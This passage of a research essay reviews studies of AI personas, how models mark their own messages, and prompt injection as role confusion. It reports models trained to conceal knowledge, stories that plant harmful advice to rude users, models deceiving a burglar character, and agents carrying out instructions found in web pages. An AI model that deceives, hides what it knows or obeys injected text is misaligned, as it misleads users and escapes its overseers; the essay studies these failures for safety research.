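On the router view, a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to speak as Alice in general and as Bob whenever someone mentions those games. The system as a whole would then conceal what it knows without either character lying, because Bob really doesn't know about the games.

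When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if the request were part of a computer file. If the network had strong goals of its own, as the more extreme shoggoth views hold, those goals would presumably show up there too, so this behavior counts against those views.

The other observation comes from a coin-flip test. A user's message says that Claude should do a task it likes if a coin lands heads and one it dislikes if it lands tails, and the text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it generally favoured whichever result led to the preferred task, while its base model gave each result a probability of about one half. The model was completing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences affected text outside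 the Assistant's messages. The network may have acquired these preferences itself, it may predict that events will turn out as the Assistant prefers, or it may give the Assistant's traits to other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

### Taking on a character's traits by telling its story

A more serious difficulty is that a loss mask can't distinguish what the assistant does from what it describes someone else doing. In most of the experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one about two humans. The loss covers only the assistant's message, but that message is the entire story, so the mask is 1 for every word the characters speak.

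In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which showed a helpful character starting to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

Preferences also carried over from character to model. The researchers trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which a character's body language suggested a liking or dislike for spreadsheets. The character never mentioned this preference and always gave good advice. When the model later had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, it chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time if the character had seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% if the character had seemed to dislike them.

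The model was more likely to adopt a character's traits when the character was similar to the Assistant. In one set of stories, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Instructing the model to be dismissive reversed this pattern. In preliminary tests, traits did not transfer much better from stories about AI characters than from stories about humans.

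*Story Imprinting* argues that this complicates the persona selection model, because a story about someone else is not direct evidence of who the Assistant is, and no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something. A defender could reply that the stories teach the language model what helpful characters do, and that the Assistant is one of them. That would explain why similarity matters, but "selection" would then have to include acquiring habits that the selected persona did not have before.

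*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds an assistant character to the pretraining text. This reduced misalignment after post-training only if the post-training examples matched that character. Using the same assistant label in both stages made little difference. The examples seem to mostly determine which character the model speaks as, while the label shows it where to speak.

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* criticises how persona theory is used more than the evidence for it. It calls the theory an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour, and considers it a risky safety plan for superintelligence. Marks and colleagues themselves expect that much more reinforcement learning could create goals that come from no persona, since networks trained from scratch can learn to win at chess without a human character to imitate.

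### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of the language models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. They used a language model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each role.

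The researchers then looked for the direction along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultant end. To get a direction they could use in any model, they subtracted one average from another:

Assistant Axis = average as the default Assistant − average over the roles

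Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen normally gave its real name when asked for it while playing a debugger, but when pushed this way it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Pushing two base models towards the Assistant end of the direction also changed how they completed "My job is to". They described the work of therapists and consultants more often, and a religious purpose less often. This supports the idea that the Assistant builds on human characters from pretraining and gets its identity as an AI later.

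Ordinary conversation can move a model along the axis too. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for code or help with writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model that has moved away can therefore move back towards the Assistant. Qwen, playing a broker of insider information, did so after several practical questions, and then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs.

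Distance from the Assistant end was moderately correlated with harmful answers, but the character the model moves towards also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To hold a model near the Assistant end, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for its position on the axis. With h for the activations and v for the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

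h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the position h · v is 3, the rule adds 2v, which moves the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Applying this limit to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. In a simulated conversation with an increasingly isolated user, Qwen had promised to be with them forever, but with the limit in place it encouraged contact with other people.

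The three models were not the most advanced of their time, and none reasoned before answering. The users were simulated, and a single direction is unlikely to capture everything about a character.

### Same character, different task

These experiments are good evidence that post-training gives a model a default character, and that the model can drift away from that character. They provide much less evidence about how the model identifies its task. Requests to fix a program and to write a checklist both keep the model near the Assistant end, so its position doesn't show which task it is working on. And a model that calls itself Alex Carter might still fix the bug it was asked to fix.

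A helpful character comes with a general rule, to adopt the user's goal, but the model can follow it only if it knows which words are the user's. If a web page contains the sentence "delete the old files", a helpful assistant could obey the page by mistake without becoming any less helpful in character. The axis also can't distinguish two copies of an assistant in one conversation, since both have the same default character. If one copy takes over the other's part, a failure called echoing, its position on the axis might not change.

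An experiment could test whether a stable character helps a model keep to its own task. The model would receive one assignment from its user and read a different one in a retrieved document, with and without the limit on its position. If the limit made the model less likely to carry out the document's assignment, drifting out of character would be part of the cause of that error. If the error rate stayed the same, the model would need another way to keep the two assignments apart, perhaps one that builds on a self-index for its own messages.

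## Do language models mark their own messages internally?

A chat template puts a role label in front of every message. A model could use these labels to distinguish its user's assignment from one it reads in a document, but their presence in the input doesn't show whether it does. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting trace of the label inside 25 open-weight models from 14 developers.

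A self-index marks a message as belonging to the model's own role, much as corollary discharge marks a cricket's own song. This is different from self-reference, the ability to recognise one's own messages when asked. Nearly all animals have some form of corollary discharge but few species pass a mirror test, so a model might also have a self-index without self-reference.

### One text, three senders

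Li and colleagues wrote 150 short descriptions, such as a list of the entries on a ledger page. None contained "I", "you", an instruction or the name of a role. They put each text into an assistant message, a user message and a system message. Only the role label and any formatting the template adds with it changed, so any difference in how the model represents the text has to come from its assigned sender.

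No model had written any of these texts, so the test is whether a model marks a message that its input *presents* as its own. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is the conversation in its input.

They describe the model's internal state at each token of the message as a sum:

h(role) ≈ c + u × [role is assistant] + ε

The vector c represents the content and is the same for all three senders. The offset u is the self-index and appears only in the assistant version. The term ε covers everything else, including any difference between a user message and a system message.

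If u is large compared with ε, the user and system versions of a text lie close together and the assistant version lies further away. A ratio of distances tests this:

R(A) = D(U, S) / ½ [D(A, U) + D(A, S)]

If the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 8 from each, R(A) is 2/8 = 0.25, and the ratios for the user and system versions are both 8/5 = 1.6. If all three versions are equally far apart, every ratio is 1. A layer carries the self-index if R(A) is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the 75 texts kept for testing. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the network carries it.

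Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version stood apart at all 64 layers for every test text.

Two further measures check whether this geometry affects the model's processing. The first uses the model's predictions of the next token, which it makes at every position it reads. Li and colleagues compared these predictions across senders using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For small offsets, the divergence should in theory grow with the square of the distance. The assistant version's divergence, relative to the divergence between the user and system versions, should then be about 1/R(A)², or 16 when R(A) is 0.25. Ranking the 25 models by their measured ratios gave almost the predicted order, with a correlation of 0.94. The ratios grew as 1/R(A) to the power of 1.57 instead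 of 2, though the margin of error just includes 2.

The other measure is persistence. The label comes before the message, so its effect could fade as the message goes on. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last. The difference between the user and system versions kept 50%. For comparison, changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the message, such as "hospital" to "school", produced a difference that kept 39%.

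### Which models recognise their own messages?

To test self-reference, Li and colleagues asked each model to choose whether the model itself, the user or the system wrote the previous message. A model passed if it claimed to have written assistant messages at least 10 percentage points more often than it claimed to have written either user messages or system messages.

Seven models passed. Six had a self-index but did not pass, and twelve had neither. No model passed without a self-index. If the two abilities were unrelated, the probability that all seven would fall among the thirteen is

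C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. This treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss and three have "Qwen" in their names, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests.

Models that passed also differed in how many assistant messages they labeled as their own. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b labeled 97% of assistant messages as its own and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B labeled 17% of assistant messages as its own and at most 5% of the others, so it passed even though it attributed most assistant messages to someone else.

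Larger models did somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.42 with total parameters), with many exceptions. Two models with 9 billion parameters had the index at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion had it at no layer. Among the 16 models with published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, those scores showed no relation to the results.

Qwen3.8-27B has the index, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues conjecture that the index forms when developers train a model as an agent, because an agent has to distinguish its own records from what its tools return. They have not compared a model before and after such training.

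The models also differ in their templates. The Qwen3.8 template puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message, while the older templates add only the label. When the researchers left this block out and had Qwen3.8-27B answer without reasoning, only 9 of its 64 layers still carried the index, all near the start, and its probability of claiming an assistant message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When it could reason first, 51 layers still carried the index and it claimed 63% of assistant messages.

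All seven models that passed have templates that add some formatting to assistant messages. The index can form without this formatting, as it does in phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B. Gemma-4-31B's template also lacks the formatting, but the model recognised its own messages in a second version of the test, in which the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

### Editing the mark

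A pattern across models doesn't show that any of them *uses* the index to answer. Li and colleagues therefore edited it in six of the models that had passed. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They then replaced the state x at each token with

x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

where the columns of B are the eight directions and y is the state for the same token in the other version. The edit swaps the values along those directions and leaves everything else alone. If a state has the value 6 along an index direction and 3 along another, and the other version has 1 along the index direction, the edit turns (6, 3) into (1, 3).

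Removal gives an assistant message the values of a user message, and installation does the reverse. The table first shows how often each model claimed the two kinds of message without edits. The last two columns show how much of the gap between those rates each edit closed. At 100%, the model treats the edited message like the other kind, and above 100%, the edit overshot.

| Model | Claims assistant message | Claims user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
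|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every case. Installation worked less consistently and barely worked in GLM-5.3-Flash. As a control, the researchers edited eight random directions. This did little in most models, but removal using random directions closed 36% of the gap in MiMo and 21% in EXAONE, so the results for those two are less clear. The models could still read and calculate after all of the edits. With or without edits, every model was right at least 93% of the time when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers.

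Installation also helps with the worry about formatting. The models claimed user messages as their own more often after the assistant's values were installed, even though user messages contain none of the extra formatting that templates add to assistant messages.

Such edits had a precedent. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Christopher Ackerman and colleagues had found a direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct that made the model claim or deny having written arbitrary texts.

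### The secret game

A model that can identify who wrote a message may still fail to act on that information. Li and colleagues tested this with a number-guessing game, the closest test so far of whether a model's internal mark on its own messages determines which task it treats as its own.

One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. Early in the conversation, the writer of one message announces that they will be the setter. The user then tells the model to take its turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the announcement was an assistant message, because the model is then the setter, and guess a number if it was a user message. The announcement is worded the same way in both cases, and nobody asks who wrote it. The right action depends on whom "I" refers to, as with Perry and the torn sack of sugar.

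The researchers first checked, without edits, whether each model took the right part and could answer a simple control question. MiMo and EXAONE failed because they usually played the setter regardless of who had made the announcement, so a model can correctly answer a direct question about authorship and still not use the answer. The other set-ups passed under at least one of two system prompts. The second prompt had an extra sentence about answering questions that aren't moves in the game.

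In the check, these models always played the setter when the announcement was an assistant message and never when it was a user message. The table shows how much each edit changed the share of games in which the model played the setter, in percentage points. Removal should lower this share and installation should raise it.

| Model | System prompt | Removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | first | 0 | +5 |
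| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | second | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | first | −41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | second | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | first | −53 | +56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | second | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | second | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | first | −8 | +52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | second | 0 | +66 |

No edit moved a model in the wrong direction, and random edits changed the share by at most 2 points. After removal, gpt-oss-120b guessed in every game, even though the announcement that it was the setter still appeared under the assistant's label.

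The other results are more mixed. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B stopped claiming assistant messages as its own after the mark was removed, but it still played the setter in every game. It must have worked out its part some other way, possibly from the role label, which the edits didn't change. The mark therefore influences which part these models take, but in most of them it is not the only influence.

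The game is also a limited test of how an agent represents its own task. It assigns roles within a single game whose rules the model already knows, and the model gives only one reply. A test closer to the two robots would put an announcement such as "I'll fetch the red block and you fetch the blue one" in an assistant message or a user message, then follow it with a long job in which the model could drift from one errand to the other. Li and colleagues say the natural next case is agents, whose input mixes their own earlier actions with tool results.

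### Conversation without a mark

The twelve models with neither ability still hold conversations. A model can reply without marking its earlier messages because the template puts an assistant label directly before the place where it writes. It may also be able to use earlier labels. A model without a self-index may still distinguish between roles. By Li and colleagues' definition, a model lacks a self-index if it represents assistant messages as no more distinct from user and system messages than those are from each other.

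The number also depends on the order of the conversation. In the main test, the message opened the conversation, which is unusual for an assistant message. Li and colleagues also tested 17 models, most of them from the main test, with the message as the answer to a user's request. Thirteen of the 17 had an index. Gemma-4-31B, which had no index at any layer in the main test, recognised its own messages in this one. Some of the twelve may therefore lack a mark only in conversations that rarely occur in use.

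### Recognising one's own writing

Older research removes the label, leaving only the text itself as a cue, and tests whether a model can recognise text that it actually wrote.

Several studies from 2024 reported that language models could recognize their own writing, but Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found no reliable sign of it. They gave ten models a list of all ten and asked which had written a given text. The models were right 10–11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with these supposedly top-tier families.

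St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers pose the question. Models did better when comparing two texts than when judging one. They also tended to identify the text they rated higher as their own, so strong models seemed good at recognising their own text when the other text came from a weak model. This preference doesn't fully explain the results, because most models still did better than chance against equally capable ones, though only barely in the hardest format.

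Accuracy was lower when the candidate texts appeared as assistant messages than when they appeared inside a user message. This may be because models rely on role labels, so two texts labeled as assistant messages both look like the model's own. St. Amand and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Researchers found that training can change which texts a model identifies as its own. After they trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it also ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher when acting as a judge. Telling a judge that a text is its own can have a similar effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave text higher scores when it was labelled as theirs than when it was labelled as another's.

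The newest models are much better at recognising style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models which AI had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. For texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol only 59%.

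Even so, style is a poor way for a model to recognize its own messages. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the detectors usually named an older model from the same company. They also attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Recognizing a writer by style also doesn't require special self-knowledge, since Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, human-written peer reviews that had never been public.

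Activations contain information about authorship too. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it read news summaries. The classifier scored 99.2 at separating the model's own summaries from human ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The comparison included no summaries by other models, so a classifier that detected machine writing in general would have done just as well.

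### Label, style and intention

G. and Lindsey found that chat-trained models are more confident when continuing their own text, and that this extra confidence also depends on how the text is labelled. They showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replies written by itself and by four other models, presenting each as an assistant message, a user message or plain text. The model was more confident when the text was labelled as an assistant message, whoever had written it, and most confident when that text was its own. Authorship had no effect in models with about 2 billion parameters and the largest effect in those with about 70 billion.

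They also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The model's extra confidence on its own text first appeared after training on example conversations, and only when the text was in an assistant message. Further training on preferences between answers extended the effect to user messages and plain text. Some form of self-recognition can therefore develop without training as an agent, although confidence is a different measure from Li and colleagues' self-index.

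A model can also compare a message with what it was going to write. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and they sometimes began its answer themselves with haggis as the food. When asked afterwards, the model could usually report that someone else had begun the answer. But when the researchers replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it stores when a user asks specifically about haggis, it accepted the words as its own.

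The planted-concept experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points to the same kind of comparison. In G. and Lindsey's experiment, this comparison did not use the internal measure of surprise that affects the model's confidence. A model can thus have at least three ways to mark a message as its own, based on the label, the style and its earlier intention, and they can disagree. If a user pastes in the model's own earlier answer, the style is the model's but the label is the user's.

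### Making self and other more alike

Some safety researchers want models to represent themselves and others more similarly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) reasoned that this might make a model deceive others less. They took the idea from research on empathy, in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's.

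The test puts a model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap item and the other an expensive one. The model's instructions are to steal the expensive item and keep others from stealing it. Bob asks where the expensive item is, and the model deceives him if it points him to the room with the cheap one.

For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, "you" want to steal an item and have to suggest a room to "yourself". In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations for the two prompts at one layer:

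L = mean of [A(self) − A(other)]²

After this training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.3% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.4% in Gemma-2-27B and from 100% to 2.7% in CalmeRys-78B. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same in the smallest model and fell slightly in the other two. In a new treasure hunt scenario, deception vanished in the two larger models but stayed above 99% in Mistral.

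These results can also describe an agent that has adopted someone else's task as its own. The model was instructed to get the item and keep it from Bob, but after training it usually told Bob where to find it. That may be desirable in this story, because a deployed model shouldn't plan thefts. But an agent negotiating for its user also has to keep the other side's goal separate from its own, which it can do without lying.

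Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simulated agents. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned extra reward for luring a red agent to the other one. To increase overlap, they made the blue agent's activations more similar whether or not the red agent was in view. The blue agent then behaved much like one trained without an incentive to deceive. However, it may have become honest by ignoring the red agent, since an agent can't lure another whose presence it hardly registers.

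Carauleanu and colleagues accept that many tasks depend on telling self from other. In the simulation, they added a penalty for moving differently from the original agent. With the language models, they changed only one layer, using narrow prompts, then tested whether a model could still predict that Bob would look for an object where he had seen it, even though the model had seen it elsewhere. Two models stayed at 100% on this test and the third fell to 95.2%. But the test concerns beliefs, and a model could pass it while confusing Bob's goal with its own.

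*Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method relies mainly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly identify which activations represent self and other. This can be hard, as it was with Gemma, whose deception fell sharply even though the average difference between self and other in its feed-forward layers did not change. The researchers found a change only when they looked at its attention layers.

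Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future work use the assistant and user labels as "self" and "other". Training on that difference would target the self-index directly. When Li and colleagues removed the self-index from gpt-oss-120b, the model took the other player's role in every game. The secret game would therefore be a good test for any model trained this way.

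## Do language models go by role labels or by content when they judge whose words they are reading?

A model reads text from other sources as well as its own messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a recipe page, and the page says "Add these ingredients to your shopping list." The agent can mention this suggestion in its summary but shouldn't change the shopping list, because the user didn't ask it to. The sentence is part of the material to be summarised, not a new task. Attackers can exploit an agent that mistakes such material for a task.

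*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes training models to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. The usual ranking is the system message first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs such as web pages. A model can apply this ranking only if it can identify the source of each sentence.

### Structure and content

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can work out who sent a message. Content-based tracking uses the message's style and meaning. For example, a short instruction probably comes from a user, and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. Structure-based tracking uses the tokens around the message, which show where it begins and ends and who sent it.

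A language model should be able to identify who sent a message from the structure of the chat template alone. Chat templates separate messages with special tokens that cannot occur inside a message, and they usually put the sender's role right after the opening token. The model only has to look back to the most recent special token and read the role next to it, which a two-layer transformer could do.

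Training rarely forces a model to learn this rule. In ordinary conversations, text labeled as a user's or a tool's also reads like it, so a model can go by either the label or the content and get the right answer. The agent that followed an expert bot had similarly ambiguous training. Researchers have to make the label and the content disagree to find out which one a model uses.

### What models learn in place of the role

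*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 treats the same sentence differently depending on whose message it appears in. The system message restricted what the model could discuss, and an added sentence lifted the restriction. The model should obey that sentence in the system message, where it has the developer's authority, but not in a user's message, where it lacks that authority. The original model refused 74% of requests when the sentence was in the system message and 100% when it was in the user's. After fine-tuning on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, it refused 99.2% and 99.8%, so the training had made it more cautious but less sensitive to who was speaking.

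To study the problem in isolation, Wang and colleagues built a setting in which the system message always holds the instruction and the user's message is always data. Their roughly 2,300 training examples paired 50 different instructions with user messages that a model could also read as requests. In one example, the instruction is to predict whether the answer to a question will be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

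The test used a different task, checking passwords, and its user messages contained competing requests. The training data had no such messages, so a model couldn't pass by memorising what these messages look like. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded correctly in 0–10% of cases on four test sets. After training, it responded correctly in 90%, 86%, 33% and 33% of cases.

Despite these encouraging scores, the model was partly going by the type of task. It obeyed a user message that asked for a grammar check, apparently because grammar checks resembled the instructions it had seen in training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the four scores to 94%, 94%, 96% and 72%.

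The retrained model had another shortcut, which was to treat whatever came first in the input as the instruction. When a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the real instruction, its accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Accuracy fell much less when the same sentences came after the instruction. To rule out the sentences' meaning as the cause, the researchers inserted empty tokens instead, or changed only the position numbers that the network receives with each token. In both cases, the further the instruction's position was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

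The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose uses these position numbers to mark the role. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets position

k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1. With k = 8 and d = 512, the user's message starts at 521. Within each message, the numbers still rise by one per token, so the word order stays intact.

Llama improved from 33% to 62% on one of the two hardest test sets and from 33% to 37% on the other when trained on the original examples with this gap. Gemma-2-9b improved from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50% on the same two sets. On the two easier sets, Gemma already scored 99% or above, while Llama gained 8 points on one and lost 5 on the other. Retraining the tokens that mark message boundaries changed no score by more than 5 points. The gap also weakened the start-of-text shortcut in models trained with swapped examples, and it lowered Llama's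 accuracy on ordinary password checks by only one or two points.

These inputs had just one system message and one user message. In a longer conversation, a gap would show where a message starts but not who sent it, unless each role had its own range of positions.

### Role probes

A model can behave wrongly because it misidentifies the sender of an instruction, or because it identifies the sender correctly and follows the instruction anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the internals of models to distinguish these two causes.

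Ye and colleagues placed each passage of web text under five different labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations. Since the passage was the same under every label, a probe could learn only what the label itself changes. In real conversations, text with a user label also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn either the label or the style.

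They applied these probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to "reasoning" for the tokens the model had written as its private reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as one user message | 85% |

With correct labels, user text scored 3% and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue. But the reasoning text scored about the same whether its label was right or wrong.

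The result held for other roles and models. Four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters read 200 real conversations in which users' messages carried a tool label. The probes still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being "user" and at most 20% of being "tool". Rewording had a much larger effect than relabelling. Text written in the style of a model's reasoning and placed in a user's message scored 79% on average for "reasoning". Removing the style while keeping the argument lowered this to 29%.

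For the system role, position mattered most. The probability of "system" fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the text, and inserting system labels made no difference. This matches the start-of-text shortcut, although Wang and colleagues found that shortcut in models they had trained themselves.

Such misreadings predict what an agent does. In 1,000 runs, researchers had an agent summarise a web page containing a request, and varied the wording around that request. The agent carried out the request in 2% of the runs where the probe's output least indicated that the request came from the user, and in 70% of the runs where it most indicated this. The wording may also have influenced the agent in other ways, so the misreading may not explain the whole difference.

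### How style can outweigh a label

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in a model's internal representations. Li and colleagues found a self-index in 13 of 25 models, which seems to contradict this, but a model can have a self-index and still rely on style when the two conflict.

Suppose that style and label each add to a score, and that σ turns the total into a probability:

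P(user) = σ(style + label)

Suppose a model's score for whether text is the user's rises by 4 for a user's style and by 0 for neutral text, and that a user label adds 2 and a tool label subtracts 2. The model then gives neutral text a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 of being the user's under a user label and σ(−2) = 0.12 under a tool label, so the label decides. For text in a user's style, the probability is σ(6) = 0.998 under a user label and σ(2) = 0.88 under a tool label. Changing the label moves the score by 4 in both cases, but the model takes text in a user's style to be the user's under either label. These values are made up, but one of Ye and colleagues' four models gave probabilities very close to the second pair, 99.7% and 87.6%.

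Li and colleagues used neutral texts, where the label decides whose words the model takes them to be. Ye and colleagues also trained their probes on neutral text, and the probes could learn from it only because labels affect the model's activations. Label and content conflict only when the text has a strong style of its own. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b. In the secret game, where the announcement had the same wording whoever made it, editing that model's self-index often changed which part it played. In the gardening conversation, the same model treated reasoning as reasoning even when it was labelled as the user's words.

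Each probe measures activations along the direction in which a label shifts them, and style evidently shifts them the same way. The model might represent the label with less interference from style in another direction that these probes don't measure.

### Who said what

To test whether models track roles, Edelman and colleagues showed a model a conversation, picked a phrase that occurred only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. In one version, the content suggested the wrong sender. In the other, the messages contained random internet text, which gives no clue to the sender, and the formatting was misleading.

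Models relied on the two cues to different degrees. Misleading formatting led to errors by Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. So "style beats labels" is too simple as a general rule, and a model that resists one kind of error may be prone to the other.

A small experiment suggests how language models come to rely on content rather than role labels. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations in which users, tools and assistants each drew their words from different distributions, and the assistant had to respond differently to users and tools. Most of the early training data had no labels, as in real pretraining. After further training on properly labelled conversations, the network was almost always right on ordinary examples, but it attended to the words of a message and ignored the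 labels. When the researchers then trained it on examples with misleading content, it switched to attending to the labels, but it couldn't tell real message boundaries from misleading ones.

Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, behaved similarly. It initially failed both versions of the question test. Fine-tuning on either kind of misleading cue made it very accurate on new examples of that kind. Fine-tuning on misleading formatting did not help at all with misleading content, and fine-tuning on misleading content helped with only a few kinds of misleading formatting, where accuracy reached 36.2%.

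Edelman and colleagues therefore propose detecting the confusion instead of training it away. The software that runs a model always has a record of who sent each message. A linear probe can estimate, token by token, whether the model is treating the text as a tool result, and the software can raise an alarm when the estimate and the record disagree. The probes worked best when trained on whole conversations made of random tokens, where only the structure indicates the sender. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, they caught more cases than probes trained on examples of misleading text or, as in Ye and colleagues' method, on single messages. This method can't help when a model correctly identifies a request as coming from a web page and carries it out anyway.

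### From the source to the choice

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured how much a message's official role affects what a model does. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and changing only how each instruction was delivered. Counting runs with and without reasoning separately, they tested 26 set-ups and collected nearly 1.9 million replies.

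When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models went with the first 72–95% of the time, compared with only 23–63% when the lines were in separate messages. Message boundaries clearly affect which line these models follow, but not in the way a ranking of sources would require.

Models were sometimes less likely to follow a policy when it came in the official role. The researchers put a policy either in the real system message or in a user message that described it as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 set-ups. The drop may be partly because chat templates put the descriptions of available tools in the same place, since it did not occur in formatting tasks, which offered no tools. Training can make models favor the official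 role, however. OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to rank sources, and when the developer message came last, they followed it in about 88% of conflicts, compared with 54–63% for the same text under a written label.

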